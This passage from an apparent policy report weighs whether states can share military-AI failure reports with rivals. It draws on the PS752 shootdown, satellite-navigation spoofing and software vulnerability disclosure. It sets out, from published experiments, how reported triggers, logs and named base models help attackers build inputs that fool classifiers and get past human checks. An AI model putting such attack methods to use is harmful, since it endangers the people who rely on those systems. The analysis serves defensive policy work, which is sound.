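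Civil aviation can publish what went wrong because most of its hazards, such as mountains, ice and badly painted taxiways, involve no adversary who could exploit the information. The industry is more secretive about failures that a deliberate attacker could exploit. US rules on "sensitive security information" restrict assessments of weaknesses in airport security, and the results of undercover tests at passenger checkpoints are normally secret. A report on how a tester got a mock bomb past a scanner would help other airports, but the people who run the checkpoints don't publish it because it could also help an attacker.

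### Iran's report on Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. It denied responsibility for three days before admitting the shootdown. Because the aircraft was civil, Annex 13 applied, and Iran had to publish an account of a failure in its own air defences while in open confrontation with the United States. The weapon was not an AI system, but the case is the closest aviation has to a military failure report that an adversary could read.

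*PS752 Accident Investigation* (July 2020), a factual report by the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, describes four errors. After moving the missile unit, the crew failed to align it correctly with north, so its radar showed every target 107 degrees away from its true direction. The operator saw an aircraft that seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. He tried to report it 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. He classified the aircraft as a threat. Twenty seconds after trying to report it, he fired without permission, although the rules forbade firing without contact with the centre. He fired a second missile half a minute after the first.

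This is much more detailed than a notice or a category, and readers could check some of it. The airliner was at a bearing of 143 degrees from the unit, and adding the misalignment of 107 degrees gives 250, the bearing that the operator saw according to the report. The aircraft was on a course of 309 degrees, which the misalignment should have turned into 56, but the text gives 52. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that a map in the same report gives 56. Iran's final report in March 2021 changed the misalignment to 105 degrees. These small discrepancies don't undermine the explanation, but outsiders could find them only because Iran had published the angles.

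Canada, which lost 55 citizens, thought the final report left out the most important part. In a Transportation Safety Board (TSB) statement, *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called the misalignment a plausible explanation for which Iran had provided no evidence. They said the report did not explain how the misalignment came about, how crews were supposed to check it, what training the operator had, why communication failed or how commanders supervised units in the field. It also did not describe what the Revolutionary Guards, who ran the unit, had changed afterwards. Iran's investigators answered that military activities fall outside an Annex 13 investigation, and the TSB disagreed. Canadian ministers were harsher, saying the report contained no hard facts or evidence (Government of Canada, *Canada confirms receipt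 of Iran’s Accident Investigation Final Report*, 2021).

Ukraine had more rights than Canada because it was the state of the operator and of registration. Its investigators used the 60 days that Annex 13 allows to study the draft and send comments, according to NBAAI's *Ukraine submitted comments to Draft Final Report on PS752 flight accident investigation* (2021). The comments and proposals ran to more than 90 pages. According to the news agency UNIAN, Dmytro Kuleba, then foreign minister, complained that Iran had not taken them into account and called the final report a collection of manipulations meant to acquit Iran. Canada and Ukraine were both seeking compensation, so both had reasons to stress Iran's guilt. The TSB's list of omissions is more useful than the ministers' statements because anyone can compare it with the report.

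A Canadian forensic team later tried to fill the gaps with classified intelligence and public sources. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* found that the weapon's technical specifications were consistent with a misalignment, but it put much more responsibility on the unit's commanders. Four other airliners had left the airport between the time Iran said the unit moved and PS752's departure. They would probably have appeared in the wrong place on the radar too, which should have alerted the command to the error.

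The table lists the four errors beside the omissions. The last column is an inference about what a military reader could have learned from Iran's account, not a claim that anyone did.

| Error | What Iran left out | What an enemy could have used |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned radar | How the crew made the error and how it should have checked | Units may be unreliable soon after they move |
| Message that did not get through | Why the link failed and whether there was a backup | A unit on high alert can lose contact with its command |
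| Airliner classified as a threat | The operator's training and experience | A false direction may be enough to make a harmless target look hostile |
| Launch without permission | How commanders supervised the operator | An isolated operator may fire within seconds, so decoys could draw his missiles |

The safety investigators wanted largely the same facts that an enemy would want, and the failed message is the clearest example. To prevent a repeat, an engineer has to know whether the link failed because of a faulty radio, a lack of capacity or an overworked command post. An attacker would want to know this too, because it would show him how to cut a unit off. Iranian officials suggested that the command system may have been overloaded. The Government of Canada's forensic team found this consistent with its own assessment and saw no evidence of jamming. Anyone who wanted to isolate an Iranian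 missile unit could therefore learn from a public Canadian document that heavy traffic might do it.

Iran's secrecy was thus only partly effective. Its July report also did not name the weapon, but as Binnie pointed out, Iran's aviation authority had already said that it was a Tor-M1. Greece, a NATO member, has bought the same Russian-made system, so Western forces had other ways to study it. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iranian air defences, but there seems to be no public evidence that the PS752 reports helped them.

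Outsiders also cannot tell why Iran disclosed no more than it did. It could have left out the details of the command system to protect its air defences or to protect senior officers from blame. Fox and Van Themsche saw a structural reason for distrust, because the state whose forces had fired was investigating itself through a body that was not independent of its aviation authority. Canada repeatedly asked for accredited representative status and did not get it, so its experts could not listen to the cockpit recordings. Any state that leaves details out of a failure report to a rival will meet the same suspicion, even if its reasons are honest.

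### Satellite-navigation spoofing

Aviation has been much more open about spoofing, a hazard that armed forces create on purpose. A spoofing transmitter sends false satellite-navigation signals, and an aircraft that accepts them calculates the wrong position or time. Jamming, which often accompanies spoofing, drowns out the real signals. Armed forces use both mainly to misdirect drones and missiles, but the signals also reach airliners. Crews have seen clocks jump and heard warnings to pull up while cruising far above any terrain.

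Pilots and companies have published a great deal about interference with satellite navigation. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for pilots and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day in August. It also described the effects in the cockpit and suggested procedures for crews. In June 2025, the airlines' trade association, IATA, reported that losses of satellite signal in its pooled flight data had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. States around the Baltic told ICAO that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the region in the first four months of 2025. That October, ICAO's assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for interference.

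Much of the data doesn't depend on anyone deciding to file a report, because aircraft continually broadcast their position and an estimate of its accuracy. The website GPSJAM uses these broadcasts to map probable interference each day. People can also use the data to question an official account. In August 2025, Bulgarian authorities said that interference had disrupted the navigation of an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The tracking company Flightradar24 replied that the aircraft's broadcasts had indicated good signal quality from take-off to landing.

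Spoofers could use all this to see how far their signals reach and which aircraft they affect. Aviation publishes it anyway, which seems sensible because spoofers can receive the same broadcasts themselves, so secrecy would keep little from them. Tens of thousands of pilots also need the warnings, and information shared that widely would not stay secret for long. Most spoofers are not trying to bring down airliners, so knowing that a particular cockpit display went wrong is of limited use to them.

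An armed force whose drones met the same spoofing signals would be in a different position from civil aviation. Its drones would be the target, and the enemy might be unable to tell which had lost their way and which had ignored the signal. The enemy could learn this from a published report and use it to decide whether to change the signal. Civil aviation's openness about spoofing therefore shows that a hazard caused by an adversary does not always require secrecy, but not that a victim can safely publish when the adversary is targeting it and cannot observe the result.

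### Which conditions hold between military rivals

The table lists what the aviation system relies on and how each condition fares when the sender and the recipient are military rivals.

| Condition | In civil aviation | Between military rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Readers will not use the report to cause the failure | Usually holds, with exceptions such as airport security | Fails, since the recipient may have to fight the system |
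| People can report without fear of punishment | Holds for inadvertent violations, within limits | Can hold inside each force, because each controls its own discipline |
| A trusted third party receives the reports | NASA does this in the United States | Fails at present, as no body seems to have both sides' trust and access to their secrets |
| Readers use similar equipment | Holds, because many airlines fly the same aircraft | Holds in part, where base models, sensors or training methods overlap |
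| There are enough reports to show a pattern | Holds, with around 10,000 a month in one country | Unknown, because forces do not publish the numbers |
| Outsiders can check the account | Holds in part, through accredited representatives and flight recorders | Fails, because no treaty gives a rival access to military wreckage or logs |
| Someone can order a repair | Holds, through national regulators | Holds inside each state, but the sender cannot make the recipient act |
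| Everyone gains from fewer accidents | Largely holds, since a crash frightens every airline's passengers | Holds for accidental clashes in peacetime, and weakens as war becomes more likely |

A neutral recipient would not be enough on its own, though it is the most obvious feature to copy. NASA protects people who report failures by removing their names before it publishes their accounts. A body between two armed forces would also have to withhold much of each account, and the state that received the shortened version would have to trust a summary it could not check. Protection for people who report is easier to adopt, because a force can promise its operators, without any agreement with a rival, that an honest mistake with an AI system will not end their careers.

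## How a failure report can help an attacker

A state has to know which parts of a failure report would help an attacker before it can remove them. To fool a military AI system, an attacker has to find an input that makes it fail, check that the input works, and present it to a system in service. A failure report can make the first two steps easier, but it usually helps little with the third.

### From a report to an attack

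Suppose six conditions affect whether the invented coastal radar mislabels a vessel, and each has four possible settings. An attacker who knows only that the radar sometimes fails has 4,096 combinations to try, which might take 205 days at twenty trials a day. The cause given in the example report, too few training examples of small vessels in bad weather, reveals the settings of two conditions and leaves 256 combinations, or 13 days of trials. The trigger condition specifies four (rain, length, speed and transponder) and leaves 16 combinations, which take less than a day to try. Real conditions don't divide so neatly into settings, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the search can shrink.

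Few attackers could run twenty trials a day against an enemy's working radar without attracting attention, so most would practise on a substitute, such as a similar radar of their own or a model trained on similar data. They can test the substitute by trying to reproduce the failure described in the report. If the substitute makes the same mistake in the same conditions, the attacker has some reason to think that its other weaknesses exist in the real system too. If the report names a supplier or a base model, the attacker can also use it to choose which other systems to try.

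Documented car crashes have led outside researchers to a weakness that attackers might exploit. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) started from 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Neither the car industry nor the US road safety regulator had published the technical causes. The researchers suspected the flashing lights, so they filmed a car through a Tesla's front camera with emergency lights off and then on, and ran the film through four common object detectors. With the lights off, the detectors identified the car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, the confidence of at least three of them at times fell below 40%. The effect appeared mainly in the dark, and the researchers warn that attackers could use such lights on purpose.

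The public record of those crashes described little more than the category of failure, yet a series of crashes was enough to suggest a trigger condition. The suggested trigger may be wrong, because the researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector and investigators had already identified distracted drivers as a primary cause. However, the regulator told the researchers that it knew of driver assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights.

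### Four kinds of leak

A report helps an attacker most directly when it reveals the condition that triggers a failure, because the attacker then only needs that condition to occur. An attacker can easily create some conditions, such as by switching off a transponder, but would have to wait for others, such as heavy rain.

Facts about sensors and training data help an attacker less directly, but they apply to more situations. An attacker who learns what was missing from the radar's training data can guess at failures that haven't happened yet, perhaps in fog. Paul Scharre describes an American example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid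 under a cardboard box, one dressed up as a fir tree, and all eight succeeded. The Marines knew what was in the training data because they had been its subjects. This is one anecdote about an older system, but it shows that a person can exploit a gap in the training data without knowing any mathematics.

Reports also reveal operating habits and human checks, such as how long operators have to decide and which results they may accept unchecked. An attacker who fools the software still has to get past the people, and the Chinese ship was nearly boarded partly because the error looked like a routine intelligence product. If a force announces that operators now check every low-confidence radar label, an attacker knows to look for wrong labels that the radar gives with high confidence. There seem to be no public experiments on how much such knowledge helps, so the case for withholding it rests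 on common sense.

Finally, a failure report can confirm to an attacker that an earlier deception worked. In the summer of 2022, Ukraine set out wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them, and within a few weeks Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them, a senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post. Ukraine then built more replicas. As far as anyone has reported, the decoys fooled people watching drone video rather than an AI system.

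Ukraine didn't need a report from Russia, because it could see the missiles arrive. A decoy that fools an image classifier may have no visible effect, particularly if an operator overrules the result. In that case, the attacker would learn from a failure report that the decoy had worked. The sender might not realise it was helping an attacker, since a provoked error can look just like an accidental one. A rival that staged several incidents and received a report on each would learn still more, because automated methods of finding weaknesses depend on feedback from the target.

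### Why one trigger can work against a whole fleet

Copies of the same model normally give the same output for the same input. An attacker who wants ten missile batteries to misread a vessel needs to find only one trigger if they all run the same model, and perhaps ten if they run different ones. A backup system running the same model gives no protection. But each battery sees the vessel from a different angle and distance, so a narrow trigger would fail against some of them, while a broad one, such as heavy rain, could work against most.

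A shared base model also helps an attacker. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models, then tried to fool each one with images altered to fool others built from the same base model. This gave about 20,000 comparisons, in each of which the simulated attacker knew some facts about the target's training but not others. In a further test on one base model, having a copy of that model helped the attacker at least as much as knowing every other detail of how the target had been adapted.

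Developers could weaken attacks built on sibling classifiers by retraining the whole model instead of only its last layers, but attacks built directly on the base model still worked fairly well. The classifiers tested were small and used older designs, so these results may not hold for a modern military system. The attacker also needs a copy of the base model, so naming an open model such as Qwen in a report is riskier than naming a closed one.

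### Whether errors carry over between unrelated models

An attacker who cannot get the same base model needs a different one to make the same mistakes. An early experiment found that models shared many mistakes, but much of the overlap could have been chance. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to put familiar objects, such as fire trucks, in strange positions. When one image classifier misread a pose, two others trained on the same pictures misread it 99.9% and 99.4% of the time, and an object detector trained on different pictures failed 75.5% of the time. Because classifiers misread 97% of all possible poses, two with entirely unrelated weaknesses would have agreed on nearly as many failures.

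More recent work on images has found that carry-over depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) slightly changed images to fool one classifier, then showed them to three others. Under the usual test, the best method fooled the others 71.9% of the time. The rate fell to 14.3% when the researchers allowed only a quarter as much change to each pixel. It was 11.7% when they allowed the larger change but required a particular wrong answer, as an attacker would need to make a fishing boat look like a warship.

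Attacks also rarely carried over between two classifiers with the same architecture when only one had special training to resist attacks. No method carried over more than 6.4% of the time. But defences of the same type shared weaknesses. Some developers put a filter in front of a classifier to clean up altered images, and images built to get past one filter got past others 80.4% of the time on average. All the filters fed the same classifier, so this result applies best to a force that uses one classifier throughout and varies only the protection around it.

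Two other experiments found that carry-over varies a great deal. *STROKE* (2026), which covers small parts of an image, found moderate carry-over between related network designs and less between unrelated ones. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which tested models that read physical ballots, found a carry-over rate of only 0.6% for one pair of models.

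Language models seem to share more of their mistakes, at least on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

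The comparison with random choice exaggerates how alike the models are, because exam writers include wrong answers meant to be tempting. Forecasting questions don't have that problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

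A force can't rely on a second chatbot to catch the first one's errors. In the Colombian experiment, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Nobody provoked any of these errors, so they don't prove that a document written to deceive one chatbot would deceive another, but an attacker could sensibly start with them.

### Whether accidental failures can guide deliberate ones

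A failure report describes trigger conditions in ordinary language, and one experiment has tested whether such descriptions can cause errors on new pictures. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, built a program that writes descriptions of everyday changes to a picture, such as different weather or a new background. An image editor makes each change, and the program revises its descriptions until a classifier makes a mistake. The researchers then applied the successful descriptions, unaltered, to 21,500 new pictures of the same kinds of objects. The average error rate across 11 classifiers was between 42% and 44%, depending on which classifier the program had used in its search. Descriptions from a cruder search without feedback led to error rates of 27% to 31%.

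The gap of 12 to 15 percentage points is a better measure of the search's value than the 44%, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. Even the gap may overstate that value. When a search found no successful description for a kind of object, the researchers counted all the pictures of that object as failures for the attacker, and the cruder search probably had more such cases. The descriptions also often worked better on other classifiers than on the one used to find them, so they may describe pictures that are hard for classifiers in general. That would help an attacker who has no access to the target.

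Engineers already use accident reports about one system to find faults in another. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn California's reports of self-driving car accidents into 33 simulated scenes. The researchers' program varied the scenes to make 4,373 tests, which they ran on Autoware, an open-source driving system. The tests exposed 1,788 unexpected behaviours, including rough or clumsy driving as well as dangerous mistakes, and the researchers traced some of them to particular defects in the code. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) applied a similar method to 100 cases from a US crash database.

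All this was safety testing, but an attacker with a substitute system could do much the same. The written account of a failure may be the part of a record that matters most. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 US crash records and excluded 384 because the written account was redacted. The other fields, such as road type and how each vehicle was moving, were not enough for their method. But they didn't try to use the redacted records, so a more determined reader might still learn something from them.

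### From the laboratory to the field

Fooling a model with an image file is much easier than fooling a machine outdoors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. But in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods of hiding traffic signs, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Against certain functions, though, an attack worked every time.

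The researchers think one reason is that these cars remember a sign from the moment they detect it until they pass it. An attacker therefore has to fool the car only once to make it see a false sign, but at every moment to hide a real one. If a military system remembers its targets in a similar way, inventing a threat would be easier than hiding one. That would help someone who wanted to provoke a clash between two other countries.

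In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) gave a military example of why attacks on AI systems can fail in practice. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an AI system, but the deception fails if a single frame from a badly shaded angle reveals the launcher. Researchers who publish attacks often ignore changing light, noisy data and additional sensors, and assume that the attacker can get close enough to carry out the attack. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that such attacks were more useful as warnings than as weapons. They also noted that if a user has adapted a model, a weakness may exist only in that user's version.

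These objections apply less to a failure report than to a laboratory attack, because the reported failure has already happened in the field, despite real conditions such as rain, noise and a moving target. The failure may still be hard to repeat, since an investigator who has seen it once can't be sure which circumstances mattered. The attacker also still needs access. Anyone with a boat could use a trigger that involves a vessel's speed and transponder, but a trigger that depends on the wording of an internal military database is useful only to someone who can write in it.

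### What an enemy can learn without a report

In war, an enemy that can watch a weapon at work may quickly find many of its weaknesses. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by satellite navigation, not AI, but it shows how fast this can happen. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Congress in 2024 that the shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

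An attacker can learn even more from captured equipment. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and select targets on its own. Its specialists had found that the drone's computer was built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Engineers who can also copy the model from a captured drone can test it as often as they like, and they may not need many tests. When Song and colleagues could query a classifier and see its confidence scores, their successful searches averaged between 6 and 14 queries per picture.

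Officials sometimes disclose weaknesses publicly. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program that had performed badly on images from a different sensor and at a different angle. According to Defense One, he said that its confidence was 90% but it was right only about 25% of the time. Any foreign reader could learn from this that the program's training had been too narrow, but not how to find the program or fool it in service.

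A report helps the enemy less if they can already capture, query or watch the system. A report on a drone that regularly falls into enemy hands probably reveals little except how its operators use it. A report on a chatbot or command system that runs on a closed network could be the enemy's only source of information about how the system fails. Researchers have measured how often separate parties discover the same flaw in ordinary software, but there seem to be no such figures for military AI.

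### Which fields are the most dangerous

The table ranks the fields of a failure report by how much they would probably help an attacker who has no access to the system.

| Field | What the attacker gains | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A way to cause the failure | Experiments in which descriptions of failures worked on new pictures and other models |
| Logs | The trigger, even if nobody has identified it, and data for checking a substitute | Reasoning from how automated searches use feedback |
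| System | A base model to practise on, if it is open | Laboratory tests on small image classifiers |
| Remedy | Often the trigger, and the checks to get past | Reasoning only |
| Cause | A shorter search, and ideas for related failures | The Marines' trial |
| Conditions | Operating habits | Reasoning only |
| Event | Little, unless it confirms a deception or forms a pattern with other events | The Tesla crashes and the Ukrainian decoys |

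The trigger and the logs rank highest because each can contain everything an attacker needs to repeat the failure. The order of the other fields is much less certain and would vary by system. For example, naming the base model could matter more than naming the trigger if the trigger is a rare kind of weather and the model is free to download.

None of this evidence comes from an attack on a military system by someone who had read a report of its failures. The experiments used public image classifiers, exam questions and simulated cars. A force could get better evidence by giving teams of its own testers reports with different levels of detail and timing how long each team took to make the system fail. Musser, in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, recommends that governments provide test beds or enable audits for assessing the security of AI models, and such a test bed would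 suit this trial. The results would probably be secret, but the force deciding what to send would have them.

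## How software flaws are disclosed, and what happened when rivals received them

Software engineers have long exchanged reports of flaws, which can help attackers as well as the people making repairs. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, assumes that the first recipient wants to fix the flaw. But governments that might prefer to exploit a flaw have also received such reports, under a Chinese law and perhaps through a Microsoft programme. These cases are the closest public equivalents to sending a military failure report to a rival.

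### Telling the maker first

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made picture lets an attacker take over a phone. She sends the phone's maker a technical description, usually with a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the flaw. The maker gets the trigger condition and often the raw records. Its engineers reproduce the flaw, write a correction (a patch) and send it to users. The flaw gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue, and the researcher publishes the details so that other engineers can learn from them.

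If the maker doesn't answer, she can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff check the report and try to contact the maker, but may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. The date can move if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the repair requires changing an established standard.

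Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, adopted a "90+30" rule in 2021. The maker of a flawed product had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the patch. By July 2025, the team had made exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases, according to Google Project Zero (2019). One was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that the team published after 216 days.

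AI has made these periods seem too long. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero will shorten the deadline itself in stages, because software makers had warned that a sudden change would expose users to flaws that the makers could not yet fix in time. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for the flaws that Anthropic reports.

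| Who publishes | Days from report to publication |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 |
| Google Project Zero | 90, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90, then 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027 |

Project Zero applies one deadline to every flaw it reports because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, only how much harm follows. Anthropic gives software makers less time for serious flaws than for others. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

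A state that reports failures in its own military AI is like a software maker that finds a flaw in its own product. It can repair the system before telling a rival, and no outsider sets a deadline. But fielded weapons are probably at least as hard to update as critical infrastructure, and an AI failure may be impossible to repair.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them to the maker. Each announcement names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but contains no technical details. For example, *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

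The announcements are mainly for companies that build products from other companies' components. A phone maker that knows about a flaw in a supplier's chip can prepare to pass on the patch. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, responded to the worry that a notice could help attackers by calling it "an alert, not a blueprint". He argued that any complex system has flaws, so confirming that one exists tells attackers little. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about the change.

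Willis's argument is convincing for an operating system with millions of lines of code, but less so for a narrow component. It has also weakened since 2025. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. An attacker with similar tools would gain more from knowing where to look. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the list this way.

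Project Zero has to name the product because readers need to know which patch to expect. But a state could tell a rival that a military incident was unintended without naming the system involved.

### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

Making a flaw public seems to make companies repair it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated that a company's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public.

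The threat of publication may also lead software makers to repair flaws faster. Before Project Zero set deadlines, its researchers let makers choose the publication date, and many repairs took more than six months. As of July 2025, makers had repaired 95.5% of the flaws within the deadlines. One company's response time had improved by 40% over seven years. However, Project Zero is assessing its own policy, and companies had other reasons to improve.

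Companies also seem to time their repairs to the deadline. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and gives makers 120 days to repair them. The median time to publish a repaired case was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. AI tools haven't yet shortened it. The latest figure was 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 cases.

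How a report is sent may matter as much as the deadline. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had repaired 58% to 94% of the flaws reported by programmes that selected their reports carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. Of 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, 165 had led to a repair by November 2026. The programmes covered different products and periods, so the method of delivery can't explain the whole gap. Still, a state that wants a rival to act on its failure reports would probably do better to send a few that it has checked than a large file of unexplained errors. It couldn't hurry the rival by threatening to publish them, because the flaws would be in its own system.

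### How soon attacks follow publication

Attackers can now quickly turn a patch into an attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case in which AI did this in half an hour, when it once took experienced engineers days. In late April 2026, researchers published "Copy Fail", a Linux flaw they had found with a one-hour AI scan, and Iranian attackers were using it within days.

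Statistics on real attacks are less dramatic, and they don't all show the same trend. Google's security firm Mandiant calculates the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues report that this fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch.

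The security company VulnCheck tracks flaws for which it has evidence of attacks. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reported that in 2025 attackers used 29% of these flaws on or before the day they were published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) found that the share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The median delay between publication and attack fell from 120 days to 80. But the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication was about 200, much as in earlier periods, even though many more flaws were being published.

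Lbath and colleagues used the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws and found no clear change. Among flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of publication, the median delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. This median is much shorter than VulnCheck's 80 days partly because it excludes flaws that attackers took longer to use. Mandiant's figure is a mean, so a few attacks that started long before a patch can pull it below zero.

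Garrity found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, about the same share as for published flaws in general. That is reassuring about ordinary crime but less so about states, because an intelligence service that uses a flaw sparingly may never be detected. A rival that received a report on a weapon's flaw might also wait until a war to exploit it. The absence of attacks in the months after sharing a report would therefore be weak evidence that sharing it was safe.

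### How often two parties find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if nobody else finds it. Two studies from 2017 supplied the standard estimates of how often someone else does. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept for its own use. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, largely in web browsers and Android phones. It estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

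The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues studied products that many people search for rewards, so duplicate discoveries were likely. Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public, so they would have missed a foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw and kept it secret. People who find the same flaw often seem to find it at nearly the same time. For Android, the rediscovery rate reached 20% within 90 days and was barely higher after 120.

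Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching, and no comparable yearly rate exists for 2026. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three public models looked for six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The best model found three of the six, and found its assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested weaker models on flaws that another AI system had found. Repeated scans found more of these flaws, and mixing models helped further. Both experiments used code that researchers already knew to be flawed, so neither gives a rediscovery rate for ordinary searches.

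Recent cases suggest that secrecy can now fail very quickly. In 2026, a researcher who found a Linux flaw called "Dirty Frag" agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors. Third parties who had found it independently broke the embargo within hours, according to The Decoder. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026 and that attackers tried to exploit before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

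Anyone can download and search the code in these examples, so they are relevant mainly to military AI failures that come from an open base model.

### When a government keeps a flaw for itself

Intelligence agencies also look for flaws, which they may want to use against other countries. The US government decides what to do with such flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in November 2017.

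Under the charter, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. The agencies with an interest try to agree on whether to tell the maker, and if they can't, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies decides. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations or law enforcement. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The process doesn't cover some flaws, including ones that the government obtained under agreements restricting disclosure.

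The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March, and the group published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

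The public knows little about how the process balances these interests. According to an unclassified US intelligence report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The report doesn't include the number of flaws the government kept secret.

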